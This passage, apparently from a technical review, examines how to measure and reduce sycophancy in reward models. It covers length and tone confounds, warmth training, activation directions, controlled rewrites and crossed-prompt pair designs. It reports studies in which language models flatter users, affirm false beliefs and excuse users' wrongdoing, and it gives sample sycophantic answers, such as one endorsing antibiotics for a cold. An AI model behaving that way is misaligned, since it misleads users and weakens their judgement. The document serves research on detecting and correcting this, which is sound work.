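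Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or emotional tone in the comparison behind the 30–40% figure, and they warn that some of the measured gap may come from the style that each instruction produced. In their sample pair, about whether muscle turns into fat, the agreeing answer has 33 words and a chatty tone ("you're basically right"), while the correction has 44 words and reads like a textbook. If that pair is typical, a reward model that scores longer answers higher would have raised the corrections' scores, and a preference for agreement itself would be more common than the figure suggests. If the reward model scores chatty answers higher, the figure would overstate that preference.

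A majority preference for agreeing answers doesn't determine the sign of Δ either. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0, nine out of ten agreeing answers beat the corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth, which is badly wrong, wins only 2% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, the nine score about +0.41 each and the tenth about −3.89, so their average is slightly below zero. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that rare, heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Counting how often the more agreeable answer won, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did, therefore can't show by itself whether a reward model will push toward agreement or away from it.

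Developers who replace human raters with a language model can introduce a preference for agreement through the grading instructions. In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus, without mentioning sycophancy, to write rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They chose these values because a judge emphasising them seemed likely to favour sycophancy. For each value, they then trained a small Llama model with the rubric and another with a rubric favouring the opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites and 37.9% for training with a neutral judge.

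Those differences are small, given that the values were chosen to produce an effect, but the wording of the rubrics matters for anyone building preference pairs. The responsiveness rubric asks for answers "without hedging, caveats, or unsolicited corrections". Caveats and corrections add length, so a judge following that rubric would tend to reward brevity along with agreement.

### Where agreeing answers are shorter

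Lamparth and colleagues measured the link between agreement and length in replies to posts about personal conflicts. The posts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, and the researchers kept only those where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Eight language models had written 14,375 replies to these posts, and a language model had labelled 39% of the replies as endorsing the poster's behaviour.

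The endorsing replies were 124.5 characters shorter, or about 20 words, with a 95% confidence interval of 109 to 140 characters. That estimate accounts for differences in typical length between models and between posts. When the researchers accounted only for differences between models, the endorsing replies were 73.3 characters shorter. They were shorter on average in only six of the eight models.

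The result depends on the measure of agreement. The models had also answered a separate question about whether each poster was at fault. Replies from models that cleared the poster were only 15 characters shorter, and the confidence interval just included zero. These verdicts matched the endorsement labels in 72% of cases. The labels are the better guide here because they describe the text whose length the researchers measured. A developer who checked for a length confound using only the verdicts might have wrongly concluded that there wasn't one.

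The data are observational, and the judge may have contributed to the pattern. A longer reply has more room for criticism, and one criticism may be enough for the judge not to label it sycophantic. Sycophantic replies may also be shorter because they leave out the other side of a quarrel. Lamparth and colleagues cite an exploratory finding by Cheng and colleagues, who assembled the dataset, that sycophantic replies referred less often to the other person's point of view.

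### Where agreeing answers are longer

An audit of Google's Gemini models found the opposite relation overall. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, collected 8,830 answers from eight model variants to 350 prompts designed to tempt a model into pleasing the user. A Gemini model scored each answer for sycophancy from 1 to 5. In a sample of 1,200 answers, the rank correlation between length and sycophancy was +0.178. (A rank correlation runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two orderings match.)

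That correlation is weak overall, but it varies widely by type of prompt. It was +0.548 when the user claimed expertise or authority, +0.510 when the user asked for help with something unethical, and −0.163 when the user demanded praise for their intellect or abilities.

Keough can't tell whether the judge scores long answers as more sycophantic because they are long or because they contain more flattery, "since praise takes words". When users demanded praise, however, the most sycophantic answers tended to be short and effusive. This negative correlation is evidence against a judge that simply gives longer answers higher scores.

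Refusals may explain part of the positive correlations. Keough had four judges explain their scores for the same sample. In the two categories where longer answers were most clearly more sycophantic, the judges almost never wrote that a prompt asked for nothing harmful, so the alternative to pleasing the user was often to refuse. A refusal can take one sentence, while complying may take a page. The +0.548 correlation may therefore reflect compliance more than flattery.

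The sample also mixes answers written under different system instructions. One made the model write out a fact-check before replying, and another told it to challenge false premises. Such instructions can change length and sycophancy together. The sycophancy scores are also rough. On 73 answers that people also rated, the judge's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with the human ratings. The raters, Keough and four people close to him, also agreed poorly with one another. The changes in the correlation's direction between categories are more useful than its exact values.

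Agreement and length may also be connected inside reward models. Lamparth and colleagues cite 2026 work by Beigi and colleagues on answers that exploit a reward model's bias toward either sycophancy or verbosity. Both kinds of answers occupied nearly the same region of the reward model's internal representation, and a detector trained on either kind also worked on the other. In that work, sycophancy was associated with longer answers.

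### What each direction would teach

An endorsement can be very short because the user has already supplied the claim. "Yes, antibiotics will clear up your cold" takes seven words. A correction has to replace the claim. In the antibiotics example, the honest answer has 17 words on why the claim is false and six on what to do instead. A tactful writer might add a sentence acknowledging how miserable a cold is.

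Flattery can make the agreeing answer the longer one. The approval-seeking answer in that example is 41 words long because it adds compliments and help with the mistaken plan. Whether the agreeing answer is longer or shorter therefore depends on the kind of agreement the developer asked for. An instruction to "agree with the user" may produce the seven-word answer, while "please the user" may produce the 41-word one.

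A developer who pairs honest answers with longer, flattering ones risks teaching a reward model to deduct points for each word. If the rejected answers are bare endorsements, the honest answers are longer, and the risk is that the model learns to add points for each word. The table shows how the antibiotics example would be scored if the reward model learned only a rate of 0.05 points per word.

| What the reward model learned | Chance it gives the honest answer against 41 words of flattery | Chance it gives the honest answer against a bare "yes" |
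|---|---|---|
| Deduct 0.05 points per word | 71% | 31% |
| Add 0.05 points per word | 29% | 69% |

In each row, the reward model does well on the kind of pair it was trained on but scores the false answer higher on the other kind. A model trained to give long, flattering answers low scores would score curt endorsements higher than the true answer, while one trained to give curt endorsements low scores would do the same for the long, flattering answer, which includes instructions for taking useless antibiotics.

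Mixing the two kinds of pair in equal numbers would nearly cancel the overall advantage of either length rule. But a reward model also receives the prompt, so if the false answers are terse in pairs about personal conflicts and gushing in pairs about creative work, it can learn to favour long answers about conflicts and short ones about creative work. Average lengths across the whole dataset would look balanced, so the developer would have to compare lengths separately for each kind of prompt. Keough's overall figure of +0.178 similarly obscures the +0.548 and −0.163 within it.

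## Is a warm tone part of approval-seeking or a separate feature?

The approval-seeking answer in the antibiotics example is much warmer than the honest one. A developer could match the two answers in tone, just as one might match them in length. But the reward model learns only from differences between the answers, so it would then learn nothing about tone from the pair. That is fine if warmth is only a manner of speaking, but if praise and reassurance are themselves ways of seeking approval, matching them removes part of what the pair is meant to teach.

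### The case for counting warmth

Most tests of sycophancy need a user who states a checkable belief, such as "Nice is the capital of France", but people who ask for personal advice rarely state one. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Social Sycophancy* that a model can still flatter these people by protecting their "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person tries to maintain in front of others. Positive face is the wish for affirmation, and negative face is the wish to be free of imposition. The paper defines social sycophancy as preserving either one to excess.

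The ELEPHANT benchmark compares models with people. Eight models answered 3,027 open-ended questions about personal problems, and GPT-4o checked the models' answers and the human answers for four behaviours.

| Behaviour | What counts | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | reassurance and empathy without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Indirect language | hedged suggestions instead of instructions | 87% | 20% |
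| Indirect action | advice to cope or reflect, not to change the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepting the framing | taking the user's assumptions for granted | 90% | 60% |

The researchers measured a fifth behaviour, moral endorsement, on posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 42% of cases where the top comment blamed the poster.

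The best argument for counting warmth as part of approval-seeking is that reassurance can express agreement with something the user never said. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I think I did something wrong", and a model that replies, "You did what's right for you". The reply contradicts the user's words but affirms the user, so a test that only compares the answer with the stated claim would record a disagreement. Similarly, "well done for acting so quickly" endorses the plan to take antibiotics before the answer mentions colds.

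ELEPHANT's figures are less convincing than the argument. ELEPHANT acknowledges that validation and indirect language concern wording, while the other three behaviours concern content. It also doesn't treat the human answers as correct. People who advise strangers online can be brusque, so a gap of more than 50 points in validation shows that models are warmer than those people, but not that they are too warm.

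A later version of the benchmark has four dimensions: validation, indirectness, framing and moral sycophancy, which now means siding with the user in a conflict, whichever party the user is. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes moral sycophancy as the clearest sign of excess, because a model that clears both parties of blame has contradicted itself. Validation can't be checked this way, because a model can correctly tell both parties that their frustration is understandable.

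### The case for treating warmth as a manner

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) objects that ELEPHANT's markers overlap with conversational receptiveness, social psychologists' term for wording that shows willingness to engage with a view one does not share. Receptive speakers hedge their claims, point out common ground, acknowledge the other person's perspective and phrase things positively. They can do all of this without conceding the point.

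The researchers illustrate the difference with a user who likes a poem and asks whether the model likes it too. The model would otherwise judge the poem to be bad.

| | Keeps its own judgement | Adopts the user's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Receptive** | sees why the user likes the poem, but finds serious flaws | sees why the user likes the poem, and calls it excellent |
| **Dismissive** | calls the poem bad and the user wrong to like it | says only that it likes the poem |

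Isley and colleagues want models to give the first kind of answer, which they call "receptive independence". The bottom-right cell contains sycophancy without warmth, so a test that relied on tone could pass that answer and fail the honest, receptive one.

To test whether existing measures make this mistake, the researchers returned to the Reddit posts where the top comment had blamed the poster, and kept only replies that also blamed the poster. They gave each reply one point for each of four indicators: validation, indirectness and framing from ELEPHANT, and a measure of positivity from Sharma and colleagues. To measure receptiveness, they had a language model rate ten features of each reply, such as hedging and hostility, and weighted those features using a regression on 2,860 texts with human ratings.

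The two scores had a correlation of 0.64. The pattern appeared in the human comments and in the replies of all four models tested, and the correlation was slightly higher on ELEPHANT's open-ended questions. Some of the correlation follows from the definitions, since validation and positivity are markers of both constructs. The researchers object to this overlap, but it also means that the 0.64 reflects the measures more than how models behave. The receptiveness score is also rough, correlating at only 0.48 with human ratings of the same texts.

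Rewriting the replies gives better evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, rewrote the human comments to be more receptive, with instructions to keep the verdict. Receptiveness rose by 1.50 standard deviations, and a second model found the same verdict in 97.9% of the rewrites. Sycophancy scores still rose sharply, mainly because almost every rewrite counted as validating or as more positive. The rise in validation is unsurprising, because the instructions asked for a sign that the writer had listened. The smaller rise in the framing score is harder to interpret, because the prompt for that indicator accidentally included some instructions about validation.

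Isley and colleagues also found clear errors in the validation labels. One human comment blamed the poster and defended his girlfriend's right to avoid places where she felt unsafe. The original ELEPHANT labels counted it as validating, although it validated the girlfriend, not the poster. The researchers rewrote the prompts to prevent this error before running their main tests.

A defender of ELEPHANT could reply that the check on the rewrites accepted a softened "you're in the wrong" as the same verdict, even though the softening may leave the user less certain of having done anything wrong. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scores sycophancy separately from whether a model appropriately acknowledges what the user has shared. Neither scale penalizes politeness, but the user must be able to find the conclusion. Suppose a user asks for comments on a complaint that accuses a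 colleague, without evidence, of missing a deadline on purpose. An answer that opens with "the draft looks good" and mentions the missing evidence among minor edits is sycophantic under this rule, even if everything it says about the evidence is accurate.

This seems a better dividing line than warmth itself, but it requires a judge who reads for the conclusion, which is harder than counting reassuring phrases.

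### How readers respond

Isley and colleagues also asked 200 people to compare original replies with receptive rewrites. Each person saw five of 100 conflicts and first said whether the poster was in the wrong. They then saw two replies side by side in random order, both blaming the poster. Half of the original replies came from people and half from models.

| | Human-written originals | Model-written originals |
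|---|---|---|
| Change in length after rewriting | +6.5 words | −0.6 words |
| Change in receptiveness, in standard deviations | +2.70 | +2.20 |
| Gain in quality rating (seven-point scale) | +1.50 | +0.13 |
| The same gain, adjusted to equal length | +1.51 | +0.14 |
| Which reply the poster would listen to (−2 to +2) | +1.00 | +0.24 |
| Which author the participant would ask for advice (−2 to +2) | +0.99 | +0.20 |

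In the last two rows, positive numbers favour the rewrite. Length can't explain these results, because the rewrites were almost as long as the originals and the adjustment changed little.

The difference between the columns is more interesting than the 1.50. Many of the human comments were harsh, while the model-written originals were already 1.4 standard deviations more receptive on average. Across the 100 conflicts, people's preference for the rewrite was weaker when the original was more receptive. GPT-5.6 Terra also rewrote the human comments, so those rewrites may have been more fluent as well as kinder. In the second column, the models rewrote their own replies, so the 0.13 is a cleaner estimate of the effect of tone alone, and it is small even though the change in tone was large. It is also closer to what a developer would face, because preference pairs usually contain model-written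 answers.

Sympathy for the poster does not explain the preference for the rewritten human comments, since the gain was 1.66 points even among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong. In that group, the gain for the model-written replies was 0.12 points, with a confidence interval that just includes zero.

People's liking for warm answers doesn't show that warmth is separate from approval-seeking, because people like approval-seeking answers too. In their 2026 experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones, although the agreeing replies left them less willing to repair a conflict. Isley and colleagues avoid part of this problem by keeping the verdict fixed, but their participants were bystanders who guessed whether the poster would listen. Nobody measured whether people who have behaved badly take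 a gentle verdict as seriously as a blunt one.

One experiment by Cheng and colleagues comes closer to that question. They asked 804 people to imagine themselves in one of four conflicts from the same Reddit forum. In each, other users had blamed the poster. Each participant read one reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. The researchers varied the style separately, making half the replies warm and human-like and half neutral and machine-like.

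Reading a reply that agreed with them raised people's rating of how right they were by 2.07 points on a seven-point scale and lowered their willingness to make amends by 1.34 points. Style had no significant effect on either rating and did not significantly change the effect of agreement. The only detectable effect of style was that agreement raised moral trust (belief in the assistant's integrity) less when the reply was warm. The researchers conclude that changing an assistant's style is unlikely to protect users from sycophancy.

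The experiment found no significant effect of style, but it could have missed one of roughly a third of a point, which was the margin of error on the 2.07. Even so, agreement clearly mattered far more than style.

The experiment also tested only one kind of warmth, which combined emotion, informality and a sense of personal connection. The result is good evidence that friendliness can be separated from agreement, but weaker evidence about reassurance. The researchers included no condition with a neutral verdict because readers often took neutral replies as approval. A kind answer that avoids the question of fault may therefore work as an endorsement.

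### Training a model to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that changing a model's manner can also change its honesty, even though a writer can vary warmth and agreement separately. They had GPT-4o rewrite the answers from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve their meaning and accuracy. They then trained five models to imitate the rewrites through supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers rather than preference pairs.

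The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In some versions of each question, the user suggested a wrong answer. The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm these wrong answers, and their error rate on such questions was 11 percentage points higher.

Only around four of the 11 points depend on the user's opinion and can be attributed to deference, because the warm models also made about seven points more errors than the originals when the user expressed no belief. The warm models did worst, relative to the originals, when users expressed sadness. On questions with no stated belief, sadness widened the gap from 7.4 to 11.9 points.

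Two of the checks bear directly on confounds:

- **Cold tone.** The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Compared with the originals, the changes in error rate ranged from a rise of three points to a fall of 13. Fine-tuning on these conversations did not do the damage by itself.
- **Length.** The warm models gave shorter answers, averaging 734 characters against 877. Longer answers were slightly more accurate, by 0.32 points per 100 characters, so the missing 143 characters would account for about half a point. Adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth on overall errors from 7.43 points to 6.99.

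The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model that lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests would have missed most of the harm.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the explanation. They argue that a cold-tone control also changes the tone, so the proper control is the same data with its tone left alone. They trained three models on three versions of 15,870 conversations from the same source: the original answers, warm rewrites, and rewrites whose tone suited the topic. Training on the original answers harmed performance about as much as training on the warm ones. On a test of common misconceptions, for example, a small Llama model's accuracy fell from 74% to 65% with either version. They attribute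 the declines more to the mismatch between casual conversations and factual tests than to warmth.

This is a serious objection to the claim that warmth made the models less accurate in general, but a weak one to the claim about sycophancy. On the sycophancy test, the three models gave non-sycophantic answers only about 4% to 6% of the time before any training, and 2% to 5% afterwards. Scores that low leave almost no room for warmth to reduce them further. The control also differs from the warm version in more than tone, because its original answers had not been rewritten.

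Other results from Shi and colleagues suggest that warmth matters. They built two versions of a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. In one version, GPT-4o answered every prompt warmly. In the other, it was direct on mathematics, firm on prompts that invite sycophancy and warm on emotional support. On a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, all three models scored 7 to 29 points lower on honesty with the uniformly warm version. But GPT-4o wrote separate answers for each tone, so the warm ones may also have conceded more.

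That worry also applies to Ibrahim and colleagues, though less strongly, because they told GPT-4o to preserve the content and compared a random sample of 50 rewrites with the originals. The remaining rewrites could still contain small concessions. Training for warmth probably makes models more likely to endorse false beliefs, but the size of the effect is uncertain without an untouched control on the same false-belief questions.

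### Why one moves the other

Instructions can have a similar effect without any training. Ibrahim and colleagues got smaller and less consistent losses of accuracy when they merely told three models to be warm. Isley and colleagues measured the effect on moral verdicts by describing each conflict twice, once in the poster's own words and once in the third person, as something that had happened to "Person A". Their measure of deference is

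S = P(first-person answer blames the poster less) + ½ · P(both answers blame the poster equally).

A score of 0.5 means the model does not lean towards the person asking. Telling the models to be more receptive raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. At 0.56, the model is lenient towards the user 12 percentage points more often than it is harsh.

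The researchers then had each model write its usual answer first and revise it to be more receptive while staying faithful to its judgement. Receptiveness rose by 1.4 standard deviations for Claude and 2.1 for Gemini, yet the deference scores were 0.48 and 0.50. The test covered only 200 posts, but it suggests that warmth need not change the verdict if the model has already reached one.

The influence also runs from honesty to tone. Pulipaka and colleagues put eight models through ten-turn conversations with a simulated user who kept pressing for agreement. An instruction to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in every model, but all eight also failed more often to acknowledge what the user had shared. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed most:

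| Instruction to Gemini 3.8 Flash | Sycophancy failures | Failures to acknowledge the user properly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Prioritise accuracy | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Be accurate and warm in proportion | 24.9% | at most 2% |

The last instruction avoided the coldness but left some sycophancy. The researchers tuned it by hand against their own scoring rules, so the result shows what is possible on this benchmark, and the instruction may not work as well elsewhere.

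Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons for the link. People often soften the truth to be kind, so warmth and evasion appear together in the human writing that models are trained on. Human raters may also have rewarded warmth over correctness at an earlier stage of training. A third possibility is that, because each word a model writes depends on the words before it, an endorsement may be more likely than a correction to follow a comforting opening. That would explain why settling the verdict first helped.

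None of these explanations requires warmth and agreement to be the same thing inside a model, and there is evidence that they are not. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* examined the internal activations of several open models, which are the long lists of numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the activations over examples that showed it and subtracted the average over examples that didn't:

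w = mean activation with the behaviour − mean activation without it.

The result is a direction, w. Adding a multiple of w to the activations while the model writes should strengthen the behaviour, and subtracting it should weaken it.

In the early layers of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then partly recovered in later layers. The praise direction's similarity to each agreement direction stayed below 0.2 throughout.

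The behaviours also responded separately. Pushing the Qwen model along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, but changed genuine agreement and praise by an average of at most 1.0 point. The effects were less separate in a small Llama model, where pushing on praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

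This result is compatible with that of Ibrahim and colleagues, though the two appear to conflict. The researchers computed these directions from balanced examples, in which they had inserted praise into answers whether or not the user was right. To explain why earlier work could steer "sycophancy" as a single behaviour, they point out that a direction computed from mixed examples shifts everything in the mixture. Training on preference pairs in which compliments always accompany false agreement could likewise shift both together, even in a model that can represent them separately.

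The study also did not test emotional validation, where the dispute is sharpest. Its praise consisted mostly of stock compliments added to simple factual answers. It is still unknown whether "it's understandable that you feel this way" is as distinct from agreement as "you are brilliant."

### Deciding what to match

"Match the tone" is too vague an instruction for anyone building preference pairs, because tone covers several things that deserve different treatment. The rules of Pulipaka and colleagues suggest a division. They count undeserved praise as sycophancy even when the main verdict is right, but they expect a model to acknowledge feelings. Applied to the antibiotics example, that gives:

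| Element of tone | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for the user's judgement | "Great thinking" | Part of the fault, because the praise is undeserved |
| Acknowledgement of a feeling | "Colds are miserable" | Match, because it implies nothing about antibiotics |
| Hedging of the verdict | "Antibiotics may not be ideal" | Treat as content, because it weakens a clear fact |
| Friendliness | contractions, an exclamation mark | Match |

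Some phrases will be hard to sort this way. "It makes sense that you want to act quickly" acknowledges a wish, but a hopeful reader could take it as support for the plan. The developer has to decide in advance how to classify such cases, or writers will treat them inconsistently.

The choice about praise has the largest consequences. If both answers contain the same compliment, the pairs don't train the reward model to penalise it, and a model trained on its scores may keep flattering people while correcting them. If only the rejected answers contain a compliment, it becomes a confound again. A developer who wants to discourage both flattery and failure to correct people therefore needs pairs that vary the two independently.

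The developer must also choose how warm the matched answers should be. Removing the warmth from both is easier, but then no pair includes a warm, honest answer, and the reward model has no example of how to score one. Making both answers warm provides those examples. Shared warmth cancels out in a preference pair, so the results of Ibrahim and colleagues do not apply directly. They become relevant if the developer also trains the model to imitate the chosen answers, because the warmth does not cancel out in that training.

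A sycophancy measure that counts warmth can flag answers that correct the user. Almost all of the receptive rewrites by Isley and colleagues counted as validating or more positive, although nearly all still told the user that they were in the wrong. A developer who used such scores to filter out "sycophantic" chosen answers would discard the warm corrections and keep the curt ones.

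## How can a pair be built to differ only in approval-seeking?

Strictly speaking, a pair can't differ only in approval-seeking, because changing the verdict on antibiotics also changes whether the answer is true and what the user is likely to do next. But a developer can remove or balance unnecessary differences in length, layout, tone and writing habits.

### Matching length

Length is the easiest of these to measure. A developer can define the relative difference as

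d = |len(y₁) − len(y₂)| / max(len(y₁), len(y₂))

and accept only pairs with d below, say, 10%. The original antibiotics pair has 41 and 23 words, so d is 44% and the pair fails. The near miss, which says that bacteria cause colds, has 21 words against 23. Its d is 9%, so it passes.

Limiting the length difference to a percentage works better than sorting answers into broad bands. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, use five length bands and treat any two answers in the same band as equally long. Their middle band runs from 98 to 204 tokens, so one answer can be twice as long as the other and still count as matched.

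A tolerance limits the size of the length gap but not its direction. If the honest answer is two words longer in every pair, "prefer the longer answer" still picks correctly every time. The cue is weaker than with an 18-word gap, because a reward model would have to add about 0.69 points per word, rather than 0.08, to reach 80% confidence, and ordinary preference data would contradict such a steep rate. But balancing the direction takes little work, so the honest answer should be longer in half the pairs within each kind of prompt.

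The developer can discard or rewrite the pairs that fail. Discarding is simple, but it keeps only pairs in which the flattery happened to be brief or the correction long. It can also remove useful signal, as when Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data and accuracy fell almost to chance.

Truncation is the crudest way to rewrite an answer. Cutting the approval-seeking answer to 23 words would end it mid-sentence, at "To get the most", and a reward model could learn to reject unfinished sentences. The cut would also remove the bullet points, changing the layout as well as the length.

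Capping the length while a model writes can also change what it concludes. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) examined how models respond when a user objects to their answer. When a model had no room to finish reasoning, giving in to a wrong objection and correcting a real mistake both seemed to come from a single tendency to change the answer. With more room, they no longer did. Answers written under a tight cap may therefore be sycophantic for different reasons than answers written without one.

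Padding has the opposite problem. The honest answer would need 18 more words, and if they are phrases like "it is important to note that", filler appears on the chosen side of every pair. Padding can also change the tone. In an example from Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, told to change an answer's length or format but keep its meaning, turned the opening "You're right" into "You're absolutely right", "You are absolutely correct" and "You're spot on!" A developer who lengthened answers this way would remove a length cue but strengthen the agreement.

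It is safer to adjust length with material that both answers can share, such as the advice to rest and drink water. This takes longer, and the writer has to know the subject.

### Rewriting twice

A controlled rewrite changes one named property of an answer and keeps the rest. Suppose a developer asks a language model to remove the approval-seeking from the antibiotics answer and change nothing else. The model may also smooth the sentences or tidy the punctuation, in which case the original and the rewrite will differ in polish as well as in approval-seeking.

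Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting a second time. Let R be the reward model's score and y an answer that has the feature. Re(y, 0) is the rewrite that removes the feature, and Re(Re(y, 0), 1) is a further rewrite that puts it back. The estimated effect of the feature is the average over many answers of

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

The formula uses only the two rewritten texts, not the original answer, so any change the rewriter makes in both directions cancels out. If an answer lacks the feature, the rewriter adds it first and then removes it.

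The researchers tested the method on a feature that should have no effect: whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. GPT-4o corrected the typos whenever it rewrote a review, although nobody had asked it to. One review scored as follows:

| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | many | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | no | none | −5.6 |
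| Rewrite of the rewrite | yes | none | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points. The two rewrites have the same score, so comparing them gives the correct answer of zero. Across the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

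When Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than a comparison of average scores for long and short answers had suggested. They conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. This is a fair warning about raw correlations between length and score, but it does not account for the results of experiments in which researchers edited the length themselves. Bharadwaj and colleagues, for example, used RATE to make their pairs and still found that reward models tended to prefer the longer answer.

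RATE's mathematical guarantee assumes that the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score without interacting with the feature. The first assumption is doubtful for approval-seeking, because adding validation usually lengthens an answer and removing it usually shortens one. Side effects that reverse with the direction do not cancel. Bharadwaj and colleagues set no length limit in either of the instructions they used for their sycophancy pairs, so validation, mirrored wording and word count could all change together.

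A narrower instruction would suit the antibiotics example better: "Change only whether the answer says antibiotics will clear up the cold. Keep the tone, the advice and the number of sentences." The developer would use it to turn the honest answer into a false endorsement, use it again to turn that endorsement back into an honest answer, and pair the two rewrites. Someone must then check that the second rewrite restored the facts.

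Rewriting is cheap. Reber and colleagues spent about $60 in total on the two rewrites for 25,000 film reviews. The larger problems are that every answer begins to sound like the rewriter, and that there is no objective standard for a good rewrite, so people have to read samples and judge them.

The second rewrite is easy to leave out when making training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared double rewrites when they measured bias, but for retraining they kept the existing chosen answers and had GPT-4o add the unwanted feature to the rejected ones. Every new rejected answer therefore had GPT-4o's writing patterns, whether or not the chosen answer did.

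### Separating content from length

Kim and colleagues tried to separate an answer's content from its length. They sampled 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and used GPT-4o-mini to write variants, which yielded about 945,000 new comparisons. Half of these changed the length but kept the content, for instance by adding filler or summarising. The rest changed the content but kept the length, such as by removing details or substituting facts.

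The antibiotics example shows how the first kind works. Suppose a reward model prefers the 41-word approval-seeking answer. A rewriter could condense it to 23 words: "You're right that antibiotics will clear up your cold. Take every dose on time, finish the course, rest and drink plenty of water." If the reward model now prefers the honest answer, then under this method the earlier preference counts as an effect of length. But condensing also removed "Great thinking" and "well done", so the compliments may have caused that preference.

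The researchers flagged a pair as biased when more than half of its length-changed comparisons reversed the preference. They flagged 23,651 of 49,861 pairs, or 47%. For each flagged pair, they changed the length of the previously preferred answer to match the other answer, then marked the other answer as chosen. They also marked original answers as better than same-length variants with altered content. This gave 412,286 training pairs. The table compares a reward model before and after full retraining on these pairs.

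| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when people preferred a much shorter answer | 24.9% | 49.3% |
| Average on RewardBench, a general test | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| RewardBench's easier chat questions | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| Wins by a language model trained on the scores | 28.5% | 32.6% |
| The same wins, adjusted for length | 19.0% | 37.2% |
| Mean length of that model's answers, in characters | 2,048 | 1,118 |

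Each of these comparisons has two answers, so random guessing would get 50% right, and the large increase in the first row only brings the score close to that level. The RewardBench scores after retraining are also close to 50%. The reward model had stopped favouring long answers, but these tests don't show that it had learned to recognise better content.

The language model's results are more encouraging. Its answers were little more than half as long and won somewhat more often against a fixed opponent, even before adjusting for length. Brevity alone does not explain the higher win rate, because ODIN, a rival method, produced answers of similar length that won only 11% of the time. The retrained reward model must have learned something useful that the two-answer tests did not detect.

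The researchers' method of making pairs is less suitable for approval-seeking. In both kinds of training pair that the paper works through, the chosen answer is an original and the rejected one is a rewrite, so a reward model could learn to detect GPT-4o-mini's style. The check on content is also weak. The researchers trained a classifier on the rewrites, labelled by the instruction that produced each one, and then used it to filter the same rewrites. It removed about 1% or fewer. A rewrite that strayed from its instruction in a typical way would probably have passed. "You're spot on!" counts as unchanged content in this scheme, which may be acceptable in a study of length but not in pairs about flattery. Kim and colleagues leave tone to future work.

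### Keeping the answers and reversing the user's view

The crossed design avoids editing the answers. It shows the same two answers under prompts in which the user holds opposite views:

- **Prompt P:** "I've come down with a cold. I'm sure antibiotics will clear it up."
- **Prompt Q:** "I've come down with a cold. I'm sure antibiotics won't clear it up."

Let F be the false answer, which says that antibiotics will work, and H the honest one. Suppose the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x is

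R(x, y) = s(y) + g(x, y).

The term s(y) covers everything that depends on the answer alone, such as its length, layout and fluency. The term g(x, y) covers how the answer relates to the prompt, including whether it agrees with the user. Now let D(x) be the false answer's lead over the honest one:

D(x) = R(x, F) − R(x, H) = s(F) − s(H) + g(x, F) − g(x, H).

Subtracting one prompt's lead from the other's gives

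D(P) − D(Q) = [g(P, F) − g(P, H)] − [g(Q, F) − g(Q, H)].

Both s terms cancel, whatever their size. If g consists only of the k points that the reward model gives to whichever answer agrees with the user, the first bracket is k and the second is −k. Their difference is 2k, so half of it measures the preference for agreement.

Here are two hypothetical reward models:

| | D(P) | D(Q) | Difference | k |
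|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values truth, but also favours agreement | −1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Prefers the form of answer F and ignores the user's view | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 | 0 |

A tester who used only prompt P would misjudge both models. The model in the top row would pass because it picks the honest answer, even though it favours agreement. The user's view has no effect on the model in the bottom row, but that model would fail because it picks the false answer.

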